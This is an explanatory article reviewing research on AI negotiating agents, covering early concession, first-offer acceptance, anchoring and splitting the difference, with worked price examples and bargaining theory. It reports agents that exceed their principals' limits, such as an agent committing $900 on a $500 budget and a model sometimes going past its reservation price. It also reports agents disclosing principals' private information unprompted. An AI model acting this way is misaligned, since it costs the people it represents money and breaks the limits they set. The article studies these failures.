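# Soft bargaining and premature agreement between language-model negotiators

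## What counts as soft bargaining and premature agreement?

In automated negotiation, software makes and answers offers for a person or a firm. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do this in ordinary prose. They read the other side's messages and write replies that can propose a price or accept or refuse an offer. The *principal* is the person or firm that the model represents and that stands to gain or lose from the negotiation. The *agent* is the model together with its instructions and tools. The *counterpart* is whoever negotiates on the other side, human or AI.

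Several groups of researchers have found that these agents give away too much. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that some of the most capable models disclose their principal's private information unprompted and abandon contested positions after limited resistance. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested four small OpenAI models on the same house sale and found buyers that yielded readily, but also a seller slightly more rigid than human sellers. Whether yielding or rigidity is a fault depends on what the principal could have obtained otherwise.

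Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use such agents for supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Walmart's agents, which come from the firm Pactum, handle small contracts across thousands of suppliers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) also names Boeing and BP as customers of similar services. Companies differ in how much they let the software decide alone. At Maersk a human expert approves the final agreement, while MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* describes the systems at Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom as semi-autonomous. In *Project Deal* (2026), an internal trial at Anthropic, the company's Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking anyone for approval.

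### A used laptop

Suppose someone selling a used laptop would rather keep it than take less than $400, and a buyer would pay up to $600. The seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum are their *reservation prices*, and normally neither side knows the other's. Any price between the two leaves both people better off than no sale. This range is the *bargaining zone*, which many papers call the ZOPA, for "zone of possible agreement".

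The width of the zone, $200, is the *surplus*, the value that the sale creates by moving the laptop to someone who wants it more. At a price *p*, the buyer gains 600 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 400. These gains always add up to $200, so the price only determines how the two sides split it. If the talks end without a deal (an *impasse*), neither side gains anything. Here that would lose the $200 surplus, but it would be the right result if the buyer's ceiling were $350.

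*Soft bargaining* means conceding more, or sooner, than the principal's interests call for. *Premature agreement* means accepting a deal when one more offer, question or search would, on average, improve it by more than the extra time and trouble are worth. Suppose the seller has come down to $520, so that accepting gains the buyer $80. The buyer's agent could counter at $480, which it estimates has a 50% chance of success and would gain the buyer $120. There is a 5% chance that the seller loses patience and sells to somebody else, and otherwise the $520 offer still stands. The average gain from countering is then 0.5 × 120 + 0.45 × 80 = $96, so accepting at once is premature unless the buyer values the time and trouble of another round at more than $16. If the chance of losing the seller is 25%, the average gain from countering falls to $80, the same as from accepting, so it is sensible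 to accept at once.

Paying $650 for the laptop would be a different failure, because it breaks the principal's limit, whereas softness concerns what happens inside the limit. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a case from an experiment in which an agent committed to paying $900 for an iPhone when its buyer had $500 to spend. The two failures do not always occur together. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on price negotiations, including some with no bargaining zone. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro compromised quickly where a deal was possible but kept to its limit where none was. GLM-5.1 bargained much harder but sometimes went past its own reservation price.

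An agent can also do badly because it knows too little about its principal. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees after talking with each one for about five minutes. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about people's tastes; they traded well on the information they had. A disappointing book from that market is therefore not evidence of soft bargaining.

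### Four habits, and how to observe them

A buyer's agent concedes early if, for example, it opens at $420 and jumps to $540 after the first plain refusal, getting nothing in return. In a calendar-scheduling case from Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, which tests whether agents serve their users' interests, GPT-4.1 first proposed its user's favourite time slot, then gave in after a little pushback and ended with a poor one.

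Researchers often describe timing with a curve. For a buyer who starts at $400 and would reach $600 at the deadline, the classical formula gives the offer as

*p*(*t*) = 400 + 200 · *t*^(1/*e*),

where *t* is the share of the time that has passed. With *e* = 1 the offers rise evenly and stand at $500 halfway through. With *e* = 2 they have already reached $541 by then, the pattern of a "conceder". With *e* = ½ they are still at $450, a pattern that the literature calls "boulware", after a General Electric executive famous for refusing to haggle. (Shah and colleagues attach the two labels the other way round, which does not fit the formula as they print it.) Real negotiators can be stubborn at first, flexible in the middle and stubborn again at the end. A single exponent cannot capture that, so Shah and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve instead and measure how much of the negotiation falls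 outside the burst of fast concessions.

Splitting the difference means proposing or accepting the midpoint, but the midpoint of the offers is easy to confuse with the midpoint of the bargaining zone. The midpoint of the laptop's bargaining zone is $500. If the seller asks $640 and the buyer offers $480, the midpoint of the offers is $560, which leaves the buyer with $40 of the $200. An agent that always meets the other side halfway therefore rewards whoever opens more greedily. In Anthropic's market, a seller's agent asked about $75 for a broken folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65 after the seller's agent proposed splitting the difference. The buyer's agent had earlier advertised that it could pay up to $100. Without the seller's floor, nobody can tell from the transcript which side was soft, if either was.

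*Anchoring*, or following the first offer, happens when an opening number pulls later offers and the final terms toward it. Anchoring can't be identified from one transcript, because a high price after a high opening may reflect the item's value. Testing for it requires changing the opening and keeping everything else the same. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports such a test with a camera. The seller opened at $550 in one market and $520 in another, and in a third the buyer named a price first. Higher openings generally led to higher final prices, and prices were lower still when the buyer opened.

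Settling quickly is the easiest habit to measure. Researchers can count the rounds or messages before a deal or, in the extreme case, how often an agent accepts the first offer without a counter. In an earlier simulated marketplace from Microsoft, agents accepted the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time. But an agent can settle quickly without conceding anything. If the seller opens at $410, a buyer's agent that accepts immediately settles in one round and captures nearly all the surplus.

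### Why none of the four is an error by itself

A price of $500 agreed after a single exchange may be fair, and it took little effort to reach. When delay reduces the players' payoffs, quick agreement is often optimal in theory. In the supply-chain game that Liang and Xu study, fully rational players need only 1.25 rounds on average. Settling at the midpoint can also be reasonable, since two people who cannot see each other's limits need some rule they can both accept. An opening price can also carry information about what the item is worth.

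Early concessions can also lead to better results, so a steep concession curve does not prove a bad bargain. Zhang and colleagues ran three simple programs alongside the language models. Each gave up a fixed share of the remaining distance to its reservation price whenever it made an offer. The program that gave up 30% at a time captured 39% of the surplus, and the one that gave up 1% captured 27%. The faster program also did better among negotiations that ended in a deal. The ranking might change against another opponent, because whether the simulated counterpart accepts an offer depends partly on how fast the agent concedes.

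Holding out can also lower an agent's average gain, which is the probability of a deal multiplied by the average gain when there is one. If the laptop buyer's agent closes 99% of its negotiations at an average gain of $100, it averages $99 per negotiation. A tougher agent that gains $150 per deal but closes only 60% of its negotiations averages $90. MIT Sloan describes an agent in a large negotiation competition that was instructed to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents walked away from it so routinely that it struggled to claim value for itself.

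### The usual experiment

Most of the evidence comes from variations on one design. The researcher writes a prompt for a buyer and a prompt for a seller, gives each agent a reservation price that the other cannot see, and lets the two exchange messages in turn until one accepts, one walks away or the rounds run out. Because the researcher chose both limits, they can calculate exactly how large the surplus was and who got it.

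The choice of counterpart affects how well a test can detect softness. Shah and colleagues used self-play, in which each model played both roles, 100 times. Self-play is cheap to run, but it can hide softness in a price negotiation: if buyer and seller concede equally fast, the price may end up where two hard bargainers would have left it. Microsoft instead varied the buyer's model and always used the same Gemini 3 Flash agent as the seller. The seller opened each negotiation with a price above the buyer's maximum, and at most ten rounds followed. Zhang and colleagues went further and replaced the counterpart with a program that has a hidden reservation price, a degree of urgency and a bargaining stance. Formulas determine its offers, and a language model only puts them into words. Every agent faces the same 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller. A third of the negotiations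 have no bargaining zone, to test whether the agent can leave without a deal.

A low price for the seller in such an experiment still proves nothing until one has decided what to compare it with.

### Soft compared with what?

One way to judge a deal is to compare it with the best one the bargaining zone allows. Microsoft's measure, *outcome optimality*, is 1 for the outcome in the zone that the principal likes best and 0 for the one that the counterpart likes best. For the laptop's buyer, $400 scores 1, $500 scores 0.5 and $580 scores 0.1. The score measures how much of the surplus went to the other side, but not whether the agent could have kept more. In a price negotiation the two sides' scores add up to one, so even two flawless bargainers cannot both score above 0.5.

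An agent that accepts any offer can also do well by luck, if its counterpart is generous. Microsoft therefore adds a score for *due diligence*, the share of decisions that match those of a simple model advocate, which gathers information first, opens favourably and concedes only once better options have run out. When buying products, GPT-4.1 scored below half on both measures in 95% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were diligent in about nine tasks out of ten but still got poor prices. GPT-4.1 can reasonably be called soft, but the prices alone do not show whether the other three gave in too easily or lacked the skill to do better.

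A rational strategy is a fairer standard because it uses only the information the agent had. Zhang and colleagues can compute one because they wrote the counterpart's rules. Their "oracle" makes the best possible move at every point given what it has seen so far. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69% of the surplus but 76% of what the oracle got, because even the oracle could not capture all of the surplus. They caution that the oracle is optimal against this simulator and may not be the best way to bargain with people. Liang and Xu instead use an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each side does the best it can against the other while updating its beliefs from the offers it sees. This lets them distinguish an agent that gives money away to the counterpart from one that destroys value by delaying agreement. However, their method requires a stylised game, and an equilibrium strategy is only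 guaranteed to be the best reply to a counterpart that plays its own part of the equilibrium.

Human negotiators offer a more familiar comparison. In the house sale that Shah and colleagues borrowed from an earlier study with people, the seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. The median price was $230,000 among people, midway between these limits, and $225,000 when GPT-4.1-mini played both sides. Shah and colleagues read the GPT-4.1-mini buyer's flat concession curve as a sign of over-compliance, but at that price the buyer took the entire surplus, so if either side was soft, it was the seller. A human benchmark can show that agents behave unlike people, which is enough for some purposes, but it can't show that they bargain worse, because people also miss gains they could have had.

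All three comparisons work for a single price, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Agreeing too quickly can shift money from one principal to the other, but no other price would have left both better off. Contracts over several issues are different because the two sides rarely care equally about each issue. The laptop's buyer may need it tomorrow, for example, while the seller doesn't mind when it is delivered. *Logrolling* is conceding on an issue one values less in return for gains on an issue one values more. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of deals in which neither side can do better without making the other worse off.

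The competition in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) had both kinds of task: the sale of a chair, where only the price was open, and a tenancy and a job offer, where logrolling could enlarge the total. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) had agents negotiate a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty, and measured how far each final contract lay from the frontier. A contract short of the frontier wastes value, so a friendly agreement after two messages can leave both principals worse off than they could have been. But a contract on the frontier may not be good for a particular principal. When only the price of the laptop is at stake, every price from $400 to $600 lies on the frontier, including $600, at which the buyer gains nothing.

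## How far do first offers and midpoints decide the deal?

### Taking the first offer

The most extreme reports of early acceptance come from *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), in which a Microsoft team simulated a market with as many as 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses, each represented by a language-model agent. One customer wants crispy flautas from a Mexican restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. In a second version of the market, the customers are looking for contractors. The customer's agent searches a directory, messages businesses that look suitable and receives priced proposals one after another. It accepts a proposal by paying for it. The agent is told to meet every requirement at the lowest price, so it has a good reason to wait for a second proposal.

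The customers' agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two versions of Claude Sonnet and three open-weight models. The team measured what it called first-proposal bias by counting how often an agent paid for the first, second or third proposal it received. *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's blog post on the same experiments, gives the shares for several of the models. GPT-4o and the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B took the first proposal every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 93% of its purchases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 87% and GPT-OSS-20B in 80%. Qwen3-14B bought nothing. The bias was weakest in GPT-4.1, which took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time when hiring contractors. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, larger than that of any other competitive factor they measured.

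I would trust the direction of this result more than the multiple.

Every share in the blog post's chart is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 purchases per model. If so, Claude's ratio of 14 to 1 includes just one purchase from the slowest business, and switching one more purchase from the first proposal to the slowest would have cut the ratio to 6.5 to 1. GPT-4.1's ratio with contractors was 4.5 to 1, below the range of 10 to 30. Chance is still a poor explanation for the preference for first proposals, because an agent that picked at random among three proposals would take the first at least 12 times out of 15 in only about 3 of every 10,000 such series.

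These agents failed to search among sellers, which is different from haggling badly with one seller. Strong models with only one counterpart rarely take its first offer. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain games, the most capable models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba settled in the first round in 0.6% of the games where both sides were equally patient. Qwen3-32B, a mid-tier model, did so in 30%.

Despite this result, the agents may still be able to compare options. When Bansal and colleagues listed three identical businesses in different orders in the search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash spread their choices almost evenly over the three positions. The order in which offers arrived affected these models' choices, but the order of the listings didn't. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels shown side by side, with each choice presented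 in both orders. Five small models took the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23 responded to what the hotels offered, and GPT-5.4 was the most sensitive to price.

In Microsoft's market, increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list brings in more early proposals from unsuitable businesses, which the agents then accept. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o, which took the first proposal every time, lost the least.

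### What another quote is worth

The more the offers differ, the more an agent can lose by accepting the first one. If the businesses in the arrival test were identical, as they were in the list test, the customers lost nothing when their agents took the first proposal, although the agents had no way to determine this in advance.

Suppose instead that several people are selling the same used laptop, and that each one's quote is equally likely to fall anywhere between $400 and $600. On average, *n* quotes divide this $200 range into *n* + 1 gaps of equal size, so the expected lowest quote is

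400 + 200/(*n* + 1).

An agent pays an average of $500 with one quote, $467 with two and $450 with three. An agent that takes the first of three proposals therefore pays $50 more, on average, than one that waits for all three. The saving shrinks quickly with each extra quote, from $33 for the second to $17 for the third and $10 for the fourth.

Quotes often come one at a time, and the agent has to decide after each one whether to go on. If the best quote so far is *q*, the next one will beat it with probability (*q* − 400)/200, and when it does, it will be lower by (*q* − 400)/2 on average. One more quote therefore saves an expected

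(*q* − 400)²/400.

The expected saving from one more quote is $25 if the buyer already has an offer of $500, but only $4 if the offer is $440. So if each quote costs the buyer $4 in time and trouble, the best plan is to keep asking until a quote is $440 or less. This takes five quotes on average and leads to an average price of $420, or $440 including the cost of searching. Always taking the first quote costs an average of $504, including the $4 for asking. A buyer following the best plan would still accept a first quote of $430, so the mistake is accepting the first quote regardless of its price.

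These calculations treat the sellers' quotes as fixed, but the quotes may soon change. If customers' agents buy from whoever answers first, a seller gains little by cutting its price, and quotes may rise toward the most that buyers will pay. Bansal and colleagues expect businesses in such a market to spend their money on faster replies instead of better offers.

### How the opening number pulls the price

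Even if an agent never accepts an opening offer, that offer may still shape the final terms. Psychologists have studied this effect, called anchoring, in people since the 1970s, and bargaining researchers treat it as a standard finding. *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026) reproduces it in an experiment where an entrepreneur bargains with two investors over their shares. Tougher opening offers led to better terms when there was a deal, but they also made a deal less likely. Knowing about anchoring may not protect people much. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of property valuation in which awareness did not weaken the effect. Slow, effortful reasoning is supposed to help. Studies disagree on whether some personalities resist anchors better than others.

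Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) reported the same pattern in GPT-4 in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* They built NegotiationArena, a platform on which language models play bargaining games, and ran 100 sales with GPT-4 on both sides. The seller's cost was between 20 and 40 units of an invented currency, the most the buyer would pay was between 60 and 80, and the seller always made the first offer. The rank correlation between the opening price and the final price was 0.716, on a scale where 0 means no consistent trend and 1 means that a higher opening always went with a higher final price. Each new offer also correlated with the average of the two offers before it, which the researchers interpreted as splitting the difference.

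This habit could be expensive. In a further test, the researchers gave the buyer a limit about ten times the seller's cost, so almost any asking price was a bargain. In 41% of these games, GPT-4 countered with a higher price than the seller had asked, compared with 11% for ordinary buyers. A prompt to be self-interested made no significant difference. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 treats meeting in the middle as a necessary part of negotiating.

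The camera test in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* gives an idea of how much a changed opening can matter. The average final prices were:

| Buyer's model | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $445 | $432 | $423 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470 | $455 | $435 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481 | $476 | $486 |

For each extra dollar in the seller's opening price, Gemini 1.5 Pro paid 42 cents more, Gemini 1.0 Pro 49 cents and Gemini 1.5 Flash 18 cents. Making the first offer helped the two Pro models, but Flash paid more when it opened than in either of the other markets. Each average comes from ten negotiations, so the smaller gaps may be noise. The models are also old, since *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) already contains the same test.

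A looser comparison with newer models gives a similar figure. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) compares buyers that use a method called TMI with buyers that use ordinary reasoning. The TMI buyers' opening offers were lower by 3.74% of the list price, and they paid less by 1.95% of the list price, so each dollar off the opening offer came with about 52 cents off the final price. But the method may change more than the opening offer. The comparison also covers only items on which both kinds of buyer reached a deal in all three attempts, so it leaves out any sales lost because the opening offer was too low.

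An opening offer can also limit the side that makes it. In one transcript from *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, GPT-4o-mini has $500 to buy a camera from a seller that sets its minimum at about $400 in its first private note. The seller asks $550 and the buyer offers $480, which already gives the seller about $80 of the roughly $100 between their limits. The seller suggests meeting in the middle at $515. The buyer then lowers its offer to $475 and then to $450 before returning to $480, which the seller accepts.

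People usually move toward each other as they bargain. The paper treats these reversed concessions as a weakness of smaller models because they make the buyer's stated position less believable. They did no visible harm in this sale, since the buyer paid no more than its first offer, but a human seller might have been less forgiving. The paper predicts that such moves would often stall a negotiation with a person.

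### Meeting in the middle

The camera seller proposed $515, exactly halfway between the two opening offers. People also split the difference. A halfway price, like the one in Anthropic's folding-bike sale, looks fair to both sides but is easy to exploit.

Suppose the laptop's buyer and seller always settle halfway between their opening offers. If the seller opens at $700 and the buyer at $450, they settle at $575, and the buyer keeps $25 of the $200 surplus. If the buyer opens at $350 instead, they settle at $525, and the buyer keeps $75. Each dollar's change in an opening offer moves the price by 50 cents, even though the laptop and both people's limits stay the same. Against an opening of $700, the buyer could offer as little as $100 and still get a midpoint of $400, the seller's minimum. If the buyer opened any lower, the seller would have to refuse the midpoint. The seller can likewise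 raise the midpoint by opening at $900.

The result changes if the agents keep splitting the difference. Suppose each new offer is the average of the last two, a simplified version of what GPT-4 did in NegotiationArena. An opening offer of $700 and a reply of $450 then lead to $575, $512.50, $543.75 and so on, approaching $533. In general, the offers approach one-third of the opening offer plus two-thirds of the reply. Changing the reply by a dollar therefore moves the final price by about 67 cents, compared with 33 cents for the opening offer, so under this rule it is better to reply than to open.

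Negotiators that tend to split the difference between offers can still divide the surplus unevenly. In another set of NegotiationArena games, the seller's cost was always 40 and the buyer's limit was always 60. Prices averaged 41 when GPT-4 was the buyer, so it got nearly all of the surplus.

### Bias or information?

The sellers' costs varied from game to game, which could make first offers and final prices rise together even if neither influenced the other. A seller with a cost of 40 is likely to open higher than a seller with a cost of 20, and also needs a higher final price. The correlation of 0.716 is therefore not a reliable measure of how biased GPT-4 was.

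In a hypothetical set of negotiations without anchoring, every seller opens at the same fixed amount above its cost, and every deal lands exactly halfway between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit. If the costs and limits come from the ranges that Bianchi and colleagues used, the rank correlation between opening and final price is 0.70. GPT-4 may well have anchored, but its correlation of 0.716 is not evidence that it did.

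The camera test avoids this problem because the seller's opening changed while the seller's cost stayed the same. It shows that openings influence prices, but it is harder to tell whether that influence is irrational. A buyer who can't see the seller's minimum has some reason to treat a high opening as a sign of a high minimum, since in ordinary markets it often is. The buyer makes a mistake only by giving the opening too much weight.

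Takenami and colleagues came closer to testing for that mistake. They took 161 items from a dataset of online classified ads and had two copies of the same model bargain over each item. Each agent had a target price. For one apartment, the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. In some negotiations the researchers told the seller to open above its target, and in others they also warned the buyer that the seller was doing this. The targets stayed the same throughout, so the higher opening gave no real information about the seller. The table shows the average final price, converted from the paper's utility scores to a scale where 0 is the buyer's target and 100 is the seller's.

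| Model on both sides | No instruction | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73 | 99 | 94 |
| GPT-4 | 56 | 94 | 85 |
| Llama 3 | 41 | 85 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5 | 69 | 97 | 83 |

The warning helped every buyer, but none got its price back down to what it would have paid without the tactic. The remaining difference could be bias, since warned buyers were told that the opening was inflated. It could also arise because they weren't told by how much, or because the instruction made the sellers tougher throughout. In the apartment example, the seller's opening rose by $200 and the final price by $300, more than the higher opening alone would be expected to add.

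Models that reason at length before answering resisted high opening offers somewhat better. QwQ, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5, lost less than Qwen2.5 when the seller opened high, and lost nothing when warned. OpenAI's o1 lost about as much as GPT-4o without a warning and half as much with one. These models are now old, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

After each negotiation, the agents filled in a questionnaire about their satisfaction, but the buyers' answers were a poor measure of how well they had done. In 32 of the 50 GPT-4o cases that Takenami and colleagues examined closely, the buyer was more satisfied when the seller had opened high, even though it had paid more. They suggest that the buyers saw talking the seller down from an inflated price as a success.

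Some anchors are worth using. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of their test with price histories for 831 Amazon products and let the agents see a reference price for each product. The bargaining zones were much narrower relative to the range of possible prices, so an agent that ignored the reference price would have struggled to find them. The stronger models tended to capture a larger share of the surplus than they had without product information, and the weaker models a smaller share. The researchers attribute this to the stronger models making better use of the anchor.

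## Do agents settle sooner than people or rational bargainers would?

Agents mostly do not settle in fewer rounds than people or rational bargainers would. Small models haggled for about as long as people did over the same house, and strong models haggled for longer than fully rational players would have over the same supply contract. Some of these agents still got poor terms. The number of rounds is a poor measure of softness unless one knows how many a good bargainer would have needed in the same game, and in some games a good bargainer needs only a single offer.

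### Why rational players may agree at once

Most theories of haggling start from a game that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Two players divide a surplus. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or makes a counteroffer in the next round. They alternate until one accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each round of delay reduces a gain to a fraction δ of its value, where δ is the player's discount factor. If δ is 0.9, $100 is worth $90 after one round of waiting and $81 after two.

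Let *x* be the share that the first player keeps when it makes the proposal, and *y* the share that the second player keeps when the second player makes it. The second player can always refuse and propose in the next round, which is worth δ₂*y* to it now. The first player therefore offers exactly δ₂*y* and keeps the rest. The second player reasons in the same way, so

*x* = 1 − δ₂*y* and *y* = 1 − δ₁*x*.

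Solving the two equations gives the first player's share:

*x* = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

If both discount factors are 0.9, the opener's share of the surplus is 0.1/0.19, or 52.6%. A laptop seller who opens would ask $505, and the buyer would accept immediately. The buyer could refuse and get 52.6% in the next round, but because of the delay, that is worth 47.4% today, the same share the seller is offering.

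The buyer in this sale could not have done better, although a transcript showing one offer, one acceptance and a price near the midpoint would make the buyer look soft. A quick deal on uneven terms can also be rational. If the buyer needs the laptop soon and has a discount factor of 0.8, the seller's share rises to 71% and the price to $543. An agent that accepts this price at once has made no mistake, because its principal was in a weak position.

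A deadline changes how rational players split the gains, but not how soon they agree. Many experiments with language models stop the talks after a fixed number of rounds. Suppose both discount factors are 0.9 and the rules allow only ten offers. Whoever makes the tenth offer could take everything, and working backwards gives the first player 34%. If the rules allow nine offers, the first player also makes the last one and gets 73%. Rational players agree on the first offer in both cases, but neither split is close to equal.

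### What waiting is good for

All of this requires each player to know the other's limit and patience. Both can then work out how any refusal would end, so neither gains by refusing. When the limits are private, a refusal carries information, because some buyers lose more than others by waiting.

Suppose the laptop's seller asks $450 now and will come down to $440 in the next round, and the buyer's discount factor is 0.9. A buyer with a ceiling of $600 gains $150 by accepting now. Waiting would gain $160, worth $144 today, so this buyer accepts. A buyer with a ceiling of $480 gains $30 now or $40 in the next round, worth $36 today, so this buyer waits. The seller has charged the keener buyer $10 more without knowing beforehand which one was keener. Economists call this price discrimination, and a longer series of falling offers sorts buyers more finely.

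The keener buyer can also hold out and pretend to be the less keen one. It would do so if the seller asked for more than $456 in the first round, which limits the seller's gain from the tactic.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and seller each know only their own price limit, and neither can be sure a deal is possible, no voluntary trading procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy. Even two perfectly rational bargainers will therefore sometimes miss a deal that would benefit both, so an occasional impasse between two agents doesn't show that either was stubborn.

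### More rounds than theory predicts

Liang and Xu used a supply-chain game with private information of this kind. A buyer and a seller negotiate a contract that sets a quantity of goods and a total payment, and only the buyer knows how strong demand is. The prompts gave the agents the profit formulas, the probabilities and both sides' discount factors, but no advice on what to offer or what to infer from the other side's offers. In equilibrium, negotiations would last 1.25 rounds on average, as they would if three in four ended in the first round and the rest in the second. Across 9,840 negotiations, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba averaged 2.98 rounds.

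By that standard, the agents settled too late. They reached agreement in 98.9% of the negotiations, and before discounting, they captured 95.4% of the largest possible surplus. They then lost between 21% and 34% of that maximum to delay, depending on the discount factors.

A real principal probably would not have lost so much. The discount factor is only a number in the prompt. Another round between two language models takes seconds or minutes, and hardly any company loses a tenth of its profit on an order in that time. Liang and Xu treat the discounting as a stress test, not as an estimate of what delay costs. For most firms, the undiscounted 95.4% is probably more useful.

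The extra rounds also went with better contracts:

| Model tier | Average rounds | Share of possible surplus | Contracts that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| Flagship | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |

Liang and Xu think that flagship models use proposals and refusals to search for a good contract, while weaker models settle for a rule-of-thumb offer. If so, a weak model can take longer than theory predicts and still agree too early. A rational player needs only one round because it does a great deal of calculation beforehand, and a model that hasn't done that calculation needs extra rounds to make up for it.

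Taking more rounds did not make every model firm. When a model played both sides, the buyer's share of the surplus averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's figure could reflect tough buyers or soft sellers, but matches between companies suggest soft sellers. Alibaba's flagship kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the other companies' flagships, while Google's kept 48%. The Qwen flagship was good at finding valuable contracts but poor at keeping the value for its side, so a capable agent can still give too much away.

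The discount factors in the prompts influenced the split most, accounting for 90% of the variation that the experiment could explain. A principal can choose its own agent's discount factor freely, so a firm that would lose a lot of money by waiting can still tell its agent that waiting costs almost nothing. The best setting depended on the model and on whether it bought or sold. But both agents in these games knew both discount factors. A real counterpart wouldn't see the figure in the other side's prompt, so the effect could be much weaker in practice. When Liang and Xu removed discounting, the negotiations became longer, which suggests that the agents do hurry when delay shrinks the payoff, but less than a rational player would.

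The message format also mattered. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% with GPT-5-mini on both sides. In its book market, Anthropic found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The two findings may be compatible, because a discount factor changes what a deal is worth, while most instructions only change how an agent should pursue it.

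### As many turns as people

People often agree quickly too. Liang and Xu cite experiments on supply contracts in which human negotiators with private information usually reached a deal without much delay. They also cite a 2026 study by Kirshner and colleagues, who found that language models were more inclined to agree than people.

The most direct evidence on speed comes from a house-sale negotiation in which Shah and colleagues compared four small OpenAI models with a human baseline. They ran the negotiation once with free conversation and once with numerical offers only.

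| Negotiators | Turns, free conversation | Turns, numbers only | Median price, free conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6 | 5.1 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.0 | 4.8 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 6.2 | 5.6 | $228,500 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.3 | 4.9 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | 5.8 | 5.2 | $226,300 |

The four models together averaged 5.6 turns in conversation and 5.1 with numbers only, the same as people. Two were slightly faster than people and two slightly slower. But while people usually agreed on a price in the middle of the bargaining zone, which ran from $225,000 to $235,000, every model settled closer to the seller's floor.

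Shah and colleagues see something else in the timing of the concessions. The S-shaped curve that they fit to each side's offers is

*y*(*x*) = *d* + *b* · tanh(*ax* − *c*),

where *x* is the turn, *d* is the level around which the offers move, 2*b* is the total distance they cover, *a* is the speed and *c* shifts the fast phase earlier or later. The fast phase lasts about 1.32/|*a*| turns. Their Concession-Rigidity Index is the share of the negotiation that lies outside it:

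CRI = 1 − 1.32/(|*a*|*T*),

where *T* is the number of turns. If |*a*| is 1 and the talks last 5.6 turns, the index is 0.76. A second measure, burstiness, multiplies the speed by the distance after rescaling both, and is high when an agent concedes a lot at once.

Human buyers scored 0.64 on rigidity and human sellers 0.72. Models scored similarly as sellers, from 0.56 to 0.74, but lower as buyers, from 0.008 to 0.39. The lowest-scoring buyer was GPT-4.1-mini, which Shah and colleagues considered over-compliant, although it took the whole surplus.

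The index is misleading here because it measures how concessions are spread over time but not how large they are. This buyer typically opened at $225,000, which was also the median sale price, so its offers barely changed and there was no fast phase to measure. Shah and colleagues also describe the index as the share of turns in which an agent refuses to concede or repeats an offer. By that definition, a buyer that kept repeating $225,000 would score close to 1. Despite their instructions, the GPT-4.1-mini sellers often revealed early on the lowest price they would accept.

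A further experiment shows rigidity more convincingly. Shah and colleagues varied how good each side's alternatives were and how much time it had. We would expect people with a strong alternative to get a better price. But when the prompts included a full description of the house, GPT-4.1-nano settled at a median of $235,000 whether the seller or the buyer had the stronger position, and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in both cases. Buyers gave up the whole surplus with GPT-4.1-nano, and sellers did with GPT-4o-mini. Both models failed to respond to the circumstances, but a general tendency to please the other side can't explain both results, because one side received the whole surplus each time.

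Stronger models compare better with people. In *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark that uses business-school cases and 167 human sessions from an elite business school, frontier agents negotiated about as well as MBA students.

### Offers that are too easy to accept

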